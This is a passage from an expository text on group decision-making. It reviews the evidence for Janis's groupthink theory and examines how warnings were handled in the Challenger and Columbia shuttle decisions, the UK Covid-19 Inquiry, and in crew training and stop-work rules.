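3. Symptoms of groupthink appear.
4. The group's procedure suffers. It considers few options, ignores new information about the risks of its first choice, seldom consults experts and makes no contingency plans.
5. A bad decision becomes more likely.

In this model, cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The battery company would be prone to groupthink if the nine people were old friends, a rival was about to launch, and the chair opened the meeting by saying what he wanted.

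Janis drew many of his examples from the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 a small army of Cuban exiles, which the CIA had trained, landed there to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within days. Janis, in *Groupthink*, lists eight symptoms:

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | President Kennedy's advisers thought they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan leaked |
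| Explaining away warnings | Before Pearl Harbor, US Navy commanders in Hawaii convinced themselves that Japan would never dare to attack |
| Belief in the group's morality | A senator told the advisers about his misgivings, and Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers believed that obsolete bombers could wipe out Castro's air force |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it |
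| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser, objected in a memo but said little in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his two most senior secretaries made very different assumptions about the plan and never compared them |
| Mindguards, who shield the group from bad news | The president's brother told Schlesinger to stop pressing his objections |

Some of this was already familiar. Self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity together amount to pluralistic ignorance, which psychologists had described decades earlier.

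Janis thought that members of a cohesive group mostly talk themselves into agreeing. He expected that as they felt more accepted, they would be less afraid of being punished for speaking up, but would themselves want more strongly to avoid disunity. Schlesinger doesn't fit this very well, because he went on doubting the plan and later reproached himself for his silence. Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989 and found that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War, members had agreed in public without being persuaded in private. A secret ballot could have revealed doubts like Schlesinger's, but only because he still held them.

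### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

Janis's contrasting case came 18 months later, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy consulted many of the same people, but this time he stayed away from some meetings, and his advisers split into smaller groups and argued over several options. He chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

The two decisions are useful to compare because so much stayed the same. The advisers were probably about as cohesive as before, and they were under more stress, since the crisis could have led to nuclear war. The leader's behaviour and the procedure had changed. Janis considered cohesion the most important cause, but his own best comparison points to leadership and procedure.

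The missile crisis is also less clear-cut than it looks. According to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, McCauley split it into two decisions. The group first decided quickly that it needed a tough military response, and then considered carefully what form the response should take. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink. If the blockade had led to war, historians might well have paid more attention to that hasty decision.

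Later evidence also casts doubt on Janis's interpretation of the Bay of Pigs. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined that decision and the Vietnam escalation using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, especially the damage to their own reputations. On this reading, Janis overstated how much the wish for a harmonious group mattered. If Kennedy was mostly afraid of looking weak for cancelling the invasion, a franker discussion of Castro's air force might not have stopped him.

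Both explanations can be partly right. Kennedy's political fears may explain why he wanted to go ahead, but they don't explain why Schlesinger kept quiet. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests another possibility, that a "runaway norm" took hold both in Kennedy's group and among the advisers who helped President Nixon cover up the Watergate burglary. That sounds more like group polarisation than a wish to avoid conflict.

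### Cases chosen for their bad outcomes

Janis set out to study fiascoes, which makes it hard to identify their causes. Suppose that 80% of the groups advising presidents are cohesive and have a forceful leader, whether they decide well or badly. Someone who examines five fiascoes will then find these features in about four of them and may conclude that they caused the failures. To support that conclusion, he would have to show that the features are less common in groups that decide well.

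Janis had only two good decisions for comparison, the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. McCauley looked for eight antecedents of groupthink in eight decisions and found little difference between the good decisions and the bad. Cohesion and external threat were present in all eight, so they can't explain why some turned out good and others bad. The other six antecedents were present 21 times out of 36 (58%) in the groupthink decisions and 5 times out of 12 (42%) in the two good ones. Without Watergate, which had all six, the first figure falls to 50%.

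Historians also know how each story ended, which can bias their view of the decision, as it did for Baron and Hershey's students.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried to avoid this problem in 1979 by analysing what the decision makers had said in public at the time. In the groupthink cases, they described the issues in more simplistic terms and spoke more positively about the United States and its allies. The theory also predicts that they would speak more negatively about their opponents, but they didn't. The results support two of the three predictions, but leaders have plenty of reasons to sound simple and patriotic in public, whatever they say in private.

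In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues compared ten cases more systematically. They used historians' accounts to rate how well a standard set of statements described each group, then compared the ratings with an ideal picture of groupthink. The comparison confirmed how Janis had classified his original cases. Faults in leadership and procedure were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, but cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to it.

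These ratings still depend on accounts written with hindsight, but not every failure was rated as groupthink. For example, the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran failed badly but didn't fit the pattern.

There is also some evidence for the last link in the chain, the unsurprising claim that careless procedure leads to worse decisions. Janis and two colleagues scored 19 international crises for defects in how the US government had made its decisions. Crises with more defects tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and more international conflict. This doesn't show whether cohesion makes groups careless.

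### Experiments on cohesion and directive leaders

Experimenters can choose groups before anyone knows how well they will perform. In an experiment that Matie Flowers published in 1977, groups of four friends or four strangers discussed a school in crisis. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to encourage discussion. The groups with directive leaders suggested fewer solutions and mentioned fewer facts, but it made no difference whether the members were friends.

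Carrie Leana (1985) compared strangers with students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Each group had 20 minutes to choose which employees a struggling company should lay off. Groups with directive leaders again came up with fewer solutions. Groups tended to accept the leader's choice, although members agreed with it less in private. The students who knew each other shared more information than the strangers did, contrary to Janis's prediction.

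In a third experiment, Fodor and Smith (1982) chose leaders by their personality instead of training them. Groups whose leaders had a strong need for power discussed fewer facts and options. The researchers tried to make some groups more cohesive by offering a prize for the best performance, but this had no effect.

Aldag and Fuller object that the leadership result is true almost by definition, because a group whose leader promotes his own plan and discourages alternatives will discuss fewer of them. That objection is fair for the number of solutions discussed, but less so for the number of facts. In all three experiments, each member had some information that the others lacked, so a directive leader could keep the group from hearing the unshared facts it needs to solve a hidden profile.

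But the experiments don't show that the decisions got worse. Flowers didn't measure decision quality, and Turner and Pratkanis report that studies of cohesion and leadership style found no harm to performance.

Tests have given less support to the role Janis gave cohesion. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. They did find hints that cohesion was harmful when groups were large and it came from members liking each other rather than from commitment to the task. Michael Callaway and James Esser (1984) also found no significant effects at first. They then regrouped their data by how cohesive members said their groups were. Highly cohesive groups without a good procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions, much as Janis would expect. But this pattern appeared on only one of their two tasks,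 and only after they regrouped the data, so it needs an independent test.

Defenders of the theory can say that these experiments never created real cohesion, because telling students that their personalities match doesn't make them as close-knit as a president's inner circle. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues tried to create it in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They gave 60 groups of three students a problem about an assembly line where an ageing worker couldn't keep up. Raters scored each solution from 1 to 7, giving 3 to the obvious answer of moving him out and 7 to rotating the workers every hour.

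To create cohesion, the researchers gave some groups a name, such as Barracuda, and had members list what they had in common. Members of the other groups listed their differences. To create threat, they filmed some groups and said that they would use the recordings of dysfunctional groups in training courses. The average scores were:

| | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
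| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Under threat, cohesive groups did much worse than groups that weren't cohesive. This was the first experiment to link cohesion and threat to bad decisions. But groups with neither did just as badly, and either one alone seemed to help, though only one of those two scores (3.87) differed clearly from the two low ones. So the experiment gives no reason to avoid cohesion or pressure in general.

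The symptoms of groupthink didn't follow the model's predictions either. They weren't concentrated in the cohesive groups under threat, and members of cohesive groups reported less self-censorship. The second finding counts against the model if self-censorship is a symptom of groupthink, but it also fits Janis's remark that cohesion reduces the fear of speaking. A theory that allows cohesion to either increase or reduce self-censorship is hard to test.

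In another experiment, Turner and colleagues gave some cohesive groups under threat an excuse in case they did badly, and these groups made better decisions. The researchers conclude that groupthink is partly an effort to protect the group's image. If they're right, the battery company's chair might get a more honest discussion by giving people a face-saving reason to delay, such as the supplier's change of glue.

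### Testing the whole chain

Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the full groupthink model, and of none whose results were all consistent with it. Turner and Pratkanis distinguish several readings of the model. They found no published evidence for the strict reading, in which groupthink occurs only when every antecedent is present, or for the additive reading, in which each extra antecedent makes it worse. The evidence fits a looser reading better, in which the effects depend on the situation, but that reading makes few predictions that could be proved wrong.

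Won-Woo Park carried out the most thorough test of the groupthink model in 2000. Only two of the 23 predictions he tested received significant support, as Aldag reports in *Groupthink* (2022). Seven effects were significant in the opposite direction. If the model's antecedents had no effect and Park used the usual 5% threshold, he could expect about one significant result by chance. Chance could therefore easily account for the two supported predictions, but it is a poor explanation for the seven reversals.

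One reason for caution is that long causal chains are hard to detect even when they exist. Suppose that each of the four links between antecedents and bad decisions has a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong for social psychology. If the antecedents affect decisions only through the chain, the overall correlation is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

A researcher would need about 2,000 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and Turner and colleagues had 60. A small experiment that fails to find worse decisions is therefore weak evidence against the theory. But such a small correlation also limits the theory's usefulness. Even if every link in the theory is real, knowing that a group has the antecedents barely helps predict whether it will decide badly.

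The measures of groupthink are also poor. The Groupthink Index, a commercial questionnaire, has a scale for each of the eight symptoms. In one study, the reliability of these scales ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Part of the difficulty is that members answering such questionnaires have to report each other's private beliefs, which they can't observe.

Esser concludes that it's too early to accept or reject the theory, and that so far it has been useful mainly for suggesting ideas to test. He also argues that groupthink is like a medical syndrome, which a doctor can recognise without finding every symptom. Aldag and Fuller reply that some of the symptoms, such as pressure to reach a consensus, occur in most groups, so finding a few of them proves little. Janis took the stricter view in 1989, writing that practically all the symptoms should be present, along with the antecedents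 and the defects in procedure.

The critics have the stronger case on the complete theory, but some of Janis's advice still looks sound. He recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first, that groups invite outside experts to challenge them, and that they hold a second meeting to reconsider a provisional decision. Even Aldag, who compares groupthink to a mythical monster that farmers blame for dead livestock, thinks such advice can help groups in very stressful situations.

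There is modest evidence that groups can avoid groupthink. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met five of the seven conditions thought to lead to groupthink but showed none of its symptoms, and the researchers who studied the jury credited its methodical procedure. In an experiment, people held accountable for a group decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks.

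### What threat does to a group

Stress might harm a group's decisions even if nobody cares about unanimity. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed *threat-rigidity theory*, which says that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats in similar ways. They take in less information and control passes to fewer people, so they fall back on what they already know how to do. That works well if the threat is familiar, but badly if it's new. An engineering team that has fixed overheating batteries before may do well under pressure by following its usual routine, but the same routine could mislead it if the cause is different.

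According to Aldag and Fuller, Gladstein and Reilly tested both parts on groups that played a business simulation called Tycoon. Greater threat increased stress and restricted how the groups processed information, but it didn't concentrate influence among fewer members.

In a 1991 experiment on group decision making under stress, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found that stress made people more receptive to information from others, perhaps because they were less sure of their own judgement. This is surprising if stress concentrates authority, since senior people should then listen less to their juniors. In a later study with Joan Johnston, Driskell and Salas found that stress also made members think less about the team and more about themselves, which went with worse performance.

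Together, these results about groups suggest that stress narrows attention fairly reliably but doesn't always make leaders stop listening. A stressed chair may still be open to what the engineer says if the engineer can get the chair's attention.

### Deadlines and dissenters

Time pressure can make groups harsher toward a member who disagrees. In 1991, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster reported three experiments on the *need for closure*, the desire for a definite answer instead of continued uncertainty. In one, groups of Israeli scouts discussed where to hold a work camp, and a member secretly working with the researchers argued for an unpopular choice. The others rated the dissenter more harshly if he spoke up close to the deadline than if he did so earlier. Background noise, which also makes people want to finish a discussion, had a similar effect.

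Some of this irritation is reasonable. An objection that comes five minutes before the end may reopen questions the group has settled, and the dissenter could have raised it sooner. But test results don't always arrive early. If the two hot units turn up in testing the day before the launch meeting, the engineer will have to raise the objection when people least want to hear it.

A shorter meeting also means that people mention fewer facts, even if nobody feels any stress. In the three-person version of the battery meeting, each manager who knew a fact had a 30% chance of mentioning it. Suppose that a tight deadline halves this to 15%:

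| | 30% chance of mentioning a fact | 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that all three know comes up | 66% | 39% |
| A fact that only one knows comes up | 30% | 15% |
| The production manager hears enough to change his mind | 35% | 11% |

The gap between shared and unshared facts shrinks from 36 to 24 percentage points, which fits the earlier finding that the gap was smaller in discussions of less than 30 minutes. But the production manager needs to hear two of his colleagues' four unshared facts, and he is now much less likely to, despite the smaller gap.

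The historical evidence on deadlines is less clear. Esser reports that time pressure didn't predict groupthink in either McCauley's or Tetlock's analysis of presidential decisions. But most of those decisions were made during crises, and the effect of time pressure is hard to detect when nearly all the cases involve it.

### Very large incentives

High stakes also give people a reason to think harder. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023) tested how much this helps by giving more than 1,000 university students in Kenya problems that people often get wrong. Some problems tested whether people ignore how common something is in general when they judge a particular case. Some participants could earn more than a month's income for a correct answer.

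Participants spent about 40% longer on the problems when the stakes were very high, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. They clearly cared about the money, but extra effort doesn't help much if someone is using the wrong method and doesn't know it.

This experiment tested individuals working alone, so it can't show what groups do when the stakes are high. A group with more at stake might hire an expert or run another test, which the students couldn't do. It might also have more to fear from blame. The experiment offered a large gain, whereas a battery fire threatens careers and lives, so the stress may differ in kind. Still, the finding is consistent with what Kunreuther and colleagues concluded about individuals, so it is risky to assume that people will reason well about a launch just because so much depends on it.

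### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

People still use Janis's term, groupthink, to explain official failures, from the *Challenger* launch to the response to Covid-19. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* concluded that groupthink was partly to blame for the country's poor preparation for the pandemic. Nine witnesses and a professional institute had blamed it. The witnesses included the former prime minister David Cameron and the chief medical officer for England, Chris Whitty. Two other witnesses rejected the idea: Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, the Inquiry's expert on public health structures.

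The Inquiry used "groupthink" much more loosely than Janis did. It defined the term as the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way, which leaves out the wish for unanimity and the suppression of doubts. It also applied the term to several government departments, the devolved administrations and their expert committees, whereas Janis described small groups that meet face to face.

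There is good evidence that officials shared mistaken beliefs. They thought the UK was well prepared, and they planned for influenza, assuming this would be enough for any pandemic. Before 2020 they gave little thought to measures such as lockdowns. Public Health England had planned to test and trace only a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection. The Independent reported that Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, admitted he had been part of the groupthink.

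But people can share a mistaken belief without pressuring each other. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking, placed the UK second in the world overall and first for rapid response to epidemics. Ministers who trusted the ranking would all have been wrong for the same reason, like voters in Condorcet's model who have all read the same misleading summary.

The Inquiry also heard a more ordinary explanation for the experts' silence, which was that nobody had asked them. Peter Horby, who chaired the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, said that the health department largely decided what the group discussed and didn't expect it to go further. Wendy Barclay, a member, said that tasks from ministers and officials filled its agendas. She later realised she had assumed that other groups might be discussing the wider questions. Jonathan Van-Tam, an earlier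 chair, thought that the group should confine itself to the questions it received.

The Inquiry did not settle why the issues were neglected. It said that either no one had thought about them or no one could get enough other people to think about them and act. Neither explanation quite fits Schlesinger, who had a clear objection but held it back in the meetings.

The Inquiry would have needed evidence that people suppressed their doubts about the plans, or gave them up to preserve agreement, to show groupthink in Janis's sense. Minutes might have helped, but a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that meetings hadn't recorded dissent, so nobody knows how much there was. Most of the remaining evidence is testimony from people who may be right, but who were judging the process after learning how badly the pandemic had gone. For some of them, groupthink is also a convenient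 explanation because it spreads the blame.

The main text of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report is suitably cautious, saying that advice "may well have been affected by a degree of" groupthink. The summary, *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, says without this caution that groupthink often undermined the advice. Someone who reads only the summary will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

The cause matters because warning experts about conformity won't help much if the problem is their full agendas. Whitty suggested that advisers spend about 80% of their time on what the government has asked about and 20% on what it hasn't. That would have given Barclay's group time to consider viruses other than influenza, whether or not anyone was holding back doubts.

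## What happens to a warning after someone gives it

Schlesinger kept his objection to the Bay of Pigs out of the meetings. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* argued against it for hours the night before, with charts and photographs, but failed to stop it. A warning can change a decision only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it and that person believes it. The group also needs a rule for what happens next, because people who believe a warning can still disagree about whether it is serious enough to stop anything.

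### The Challenger teleconference

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary ring and a secondary one as backup. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

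The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the previous day from testimony (times are for Florida):

1. In the afternoon, Thiokol's engineers learned that it would be about 26°F at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.
2. At 5:45 pm they told Marshall they were worried. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting the next level of management. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only some questions that needed looking into, and alerted nobody above him in the launch chain.
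3. At 8:45 pm a larger group joined a second call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold makes the rubber harder and slower to seal. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.
4. Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled, though he added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data didn't change the existing case for flying.
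5. At about 10:30 pm Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took thirty. Boisjoly went through his photographs again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then settled the matter among themselves.
6. At 11 pm Thiokol told Marshall that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

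Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager above them, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings, because Mulloy thought the issue had been resolved at his level. At 5 am they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director never heard about the objection.

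Boisjoly testified that he kept quiet at the end because he had already given his view and accepted that managers were entitled to decide. Hardy testified that nobody had stopped anyone from speaking. Both may be right, but Marshall's managers couldn't hear the discussion at Thiokol while its line was on mute. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. He said this after seven people had died, so it is hard to know what he would have done.

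The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him.

### Who had to prove what

Contractors normally had to show NASA that a launch was safe. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he didn't notice the reversal until days later.

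The engineers couldn't have met that standard even with perfect knowledge. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held the next day. Anyone who claimed to have proved that cold joints fail would have been wrong about most of them.

When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. His best evidence came from a flight at 53°F. After it, he had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the primary one. Somebody replied that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to be the cause.

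That reply compared only the flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

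(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.3%

This comparison slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights was chosen after the results were known. Still, it would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight. NASA and Thiokol both had the records, but neither had made the comparison. More candour wouldn't have helped with this part of the argument, since the engineers were already saying everything they knew.

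### How much risk justifies a delay

A group can decide in advance how strong a warning needs to be. Let *D* be the cost of a delay and *L* the loss if the launch fails. The chance of failure is *p* if the group launches now and *r* if it waits. Launching now has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and waiting has an expected cost of *D* + *r* × *L*. Waiting is better if

*p* − *r* > *D*/*L*

Suppose a week's delay would cost the battery company $1 million, and a fire followed by a recall would cost $100 million. Then *D*/*L* is 1%, so a delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of failure by more than one percentage point. The engineer can therefore justify a delay without showing that the battery is likely to catch fire.

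If a delay would remove the risk completely, the group should wait once the chance of failure passes these levels:

| Standard | Chance of failure that justifies a delay |
|---|---|
| "Prove that it will fail" | 100% |
| "Show that it will probably fail" | 50% |
| *D*/*L*, if the loss is 10 times the cost of delay | 10% |
| *D*/*L*, if the loss is 100 times the cost of delay | 1% |
| *D*/*L*, if the loss is 1,000 times the cost of delay | 0.1% |

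Statisticians later used data from the flights before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Waiting until it was 60°F would have lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points, which was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than nine times as bad as the delay. The 13% is an extrapolation, since no shuttle had launched in weather anywhere near that cold, but waiting would still have been worthwhile unless that estimate was far too high.

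The two sides may also have had different delays in mind. In the first call, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy was thinking of 53°F as a permanent limit, which he said might rule out launching until April. Delays of a few hours and a few months give very different values of *D*. They could have postponed this one launch and argued about the permanent limit later.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the accident partly on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes a former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything."

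The rule applies afresh to each further delay, so even with such a low threshold, a nervous colleague can't block every launch for ever. A week of repairs that cuts the battery's risk from 6% to 2% is worth it, but if a second week would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.5%, the company should launch. A delay in which nobody fixes or tests anything is never justified, because it doesn't lower the risk.

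The harder problem is that the people deciding may not bear both losses. A manager who has promised a date bears much of *D* himself, while customers bear most of *L*. He can apply the rule honestly to his own interests and still launch when the company shouldn't. The rule also assumes that waiting endangers no one. For a drug that would save lives, *D* includes the patients who die during the delay, so the threshold could be much higher.

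### Normalisation of deviance or groupthink

Groupthink, a common explanation for the *Challenger* launch, fits the decision only partly. Some of the symptoms were present. Hardy put pressure on the dissenters by saying he was "appalled", and Reinartz's final question produced an illusion of unanimity. But Boisjoly and Thompson didn't censor themselves until they had lost the argument, and the 34 people on the call, who worked for two organisations at three sites, were hardly the close-knit group that Janis described.

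The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the *normalisation of deviance*, a process in which people gradually come to accept departures from what they once considered safe, because each departure passes without disaster. The history in the Rogers Commission's report fits this well:

1. The designers expected hot gas to cause no erosion of the O-rings at all.
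2. On the second shuttle flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into one.
3. Tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches cut away. Engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and NASA accepted the risk on a margin of about 5%.
4. In April 1985, a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy imposed a *launch constraint*, which should have stopped flights until everyone agreed that the problem was under control, and then waived it six times in a row.
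5. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. The engineer who wrote the request, Brian Russell, testified that he did so because he "was asked to do it".

Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn doesn't make the next any safer. A run of successes provides some evidence of safety, but less than it seems. If each shuttle flight had a 1 in 25 chance of failing, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of seeing 24 successes in a row.

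In Vaughan's account, Marshall's managers followed the rules and silenced no one. They applied their usual standards, which called for numbers, to a type of damage that everyone, including the engineers, had accepted for years. One of the charts Boisjoly showed that night came unchanged from an earlier presentation, where it had helped justify continuing to fly.

Vaughan's account explains better than groupthink does why the warning sounded weak to people who were listening, but it explains less well why Lund changed his mind within half an hour. Mason testified that a reassuring test result came up in the private discussion, in which rings sealed even with 0.125 inches cut away. That result may have influenced Lund, but by his testimony the pressure to prove his case mattered a great deal, and this pressure came from a customer rather than from a wish for harmony.

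The two explanations suggest different remedies. A secret ballot might have helped engineers who felt outranked, but managers who sincerely thought erosion was normal would have voted to launch. To resist normalisation, a group can write down beforehand which result would make it stop. The battery company might agree, before testing, that any unit above 60°C halts the launch. Someone who wants to launch anyway then has to argue openly for a higher limit. The launch constraint was roughly this kind of rule, but it failed because the same manager could impose and waive it, and nothing required him to tell his superiors.

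### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after lift-off and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

Managers had also come to treat foam strikes as normal. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster three months before Columbia's last launch. Managers classified that event as less serious than earlier foam losses from the same spot, and set the deadline for dealing with it after the next launch.

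Engineers who reviewed the film of *Columbia*'s launch had no clear view of the impact, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for such images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Bob Page, the engineer in charge of the film review, made the first request. He asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, who agreed to look into it. The other two requests came from engineers trying to calculate the damage.

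The requests for photographs lapsed without anyone deciding that the wing was sound. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the photographs and ended the effort when nobody would say they did. The engineers could not justify the photographs without showing that the damage was serious, and they needed the photographs to show that. Under NASA's procedures, managers should have made the engineers a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities. They never did, so no senior manager was responsible for the engineers' work or obliged to answer them.

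Asking for a photograph should require much less evidence than stopping a launch, because it demands so little. But information is useful only if it could change what people do. Ham told a meeting that she didn't think much could be done about damage during the flight, and if she was right, a photograph could not have helped the crew. Investigators later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle might have been possible, though risky. The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, was more cautious, testifying that it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome, according to the aviation journalist Tim Furniss.

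### Why listeners discount warnings

Most people give their own opinion too much weight when someone advises them. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger showed this in experiments published in 2000, and many others have found the same. Often it does little harm. Suppose the chair and the engineer each estimate how hot the battery will get, both are typically wrong by 10 degrees, and their errors are independent. If the chair moves only 30% of the way towards the engineer's estimate, his typical error falls to 7.6 degrees, close to the 7.1 he would get by averaging the two estimates.

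Moving only 30% of the way toward her estimate adds much more to his error if she is an expert. If her typical error is 5 degrees, he will still be wrong by about 7 degrees. He should move 80% of the way, which would bring his error down to 4.5 degrees.

Power seems to make this worse. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of working professionals, whose coworkers rated how well they took advice, and three further studies, two of which manipulated how powerful people felt. More powerful people took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the last study, they were also less accurate. Feeling powerful during an experiment is very different from running a shuttle programme, but the survey also linked power at work to taking less advice.

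People also stop listening after false alarms, and here their reasoning looks sensible. Suppose 10 out of every 2,000 products have a dangerous fault. The engineer objects to 9 of these and to 199 of the 1,990 sound ones. Only 9 of her 208 warnings are correct, about one in 23. The chair will probably conclude that she worries too much.

Even though she is wrong about 22 times out of 23, he should delay every time she objects if a delay would fix the fault and a failure costs a hundred times as much as a delay. At those costs, a delay is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1%, and her objection raises his estimate of that chance from 0.5% to 4.3%. Delaying 208 times costs 208 *D* and prevents nine failures that would have cost 900 *D*.

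Schedule pressure makes each delay look worse. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned how it would affect the next mission. She wrote that the reasoning behind an earlier decision to fly with the foam problem "was lousy then and still is", but she had been at the meeting that accepted that reasoning and hadn't questioned it.

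A late warning can also be criticised for its timing. Thiokol objected on the eve of the launch, much as the dissenting scout spoke up close to the deadline, and Mulloy complained about the timing as well as the content.

### Crew training and graded wording

Airlines have probably worked longer than any other industry on getting the person in charge to listen. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel. Investigators blamed the captain for not responding properly, and his crew for failing to understand the danger or get it across to him.

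Airlines responded with *crew resource management*, which trains captains to invite concerns and act on them, and junior crew to keep raising them. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of it in 2001. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether it made flying safer.

This isn't surprising, because crashes are so rare that an airline could easily go ten years without one even if the training did nothing.

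Part of the training deals with wording. On the morning of the *Challenger* launch, ice covered parts of the launch tower, and the head of the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that it wasn't safe to launch. One of them told the launch meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's director of shuttle engineering didn't take this as a "no", and the Rogers Commission agreed that it was ambiguous. (The ice didn't cause the accident.)

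Graded wording is meant to prevent this. In one version used in hospitals, a nurse says first that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. Everyone learns beforehand that the last phrase means stop, so the listener doesn't have to guess how worried she is. May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught 40 trainee anaesthetists a similar rule in 2009, and the trainees then challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in a simulated operation. The simulation couldn't show whether real surgeons would listen or whether patients would do better.

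### Authority to stop work

Some organisations let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe, without persuading anyone first. In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a Michigan project in which doctors in 103 intensive care units followed a short list of steps when inserting a tube into a large vein. Except in emergencies, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use within 18 months.

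The project changed several things at once, including the equipment and the routine for removing tubes, and it had no control group. When England tried a similar programme, infections fell there too, but they were already falling in units that hadn't yet joined. So the authority to stop a procedure may explain only a small part of the drop in infections.

The Michigan rule was also unusually easy to use, because anyone watching could see whether a doctor had skipped a step. Stopping work is harder when the decision depends on judgement. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop the job in April 2010, but after a pressure test gave abnormal readings, the crew accepted an explanation that made them seem harmless and carried on. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people.

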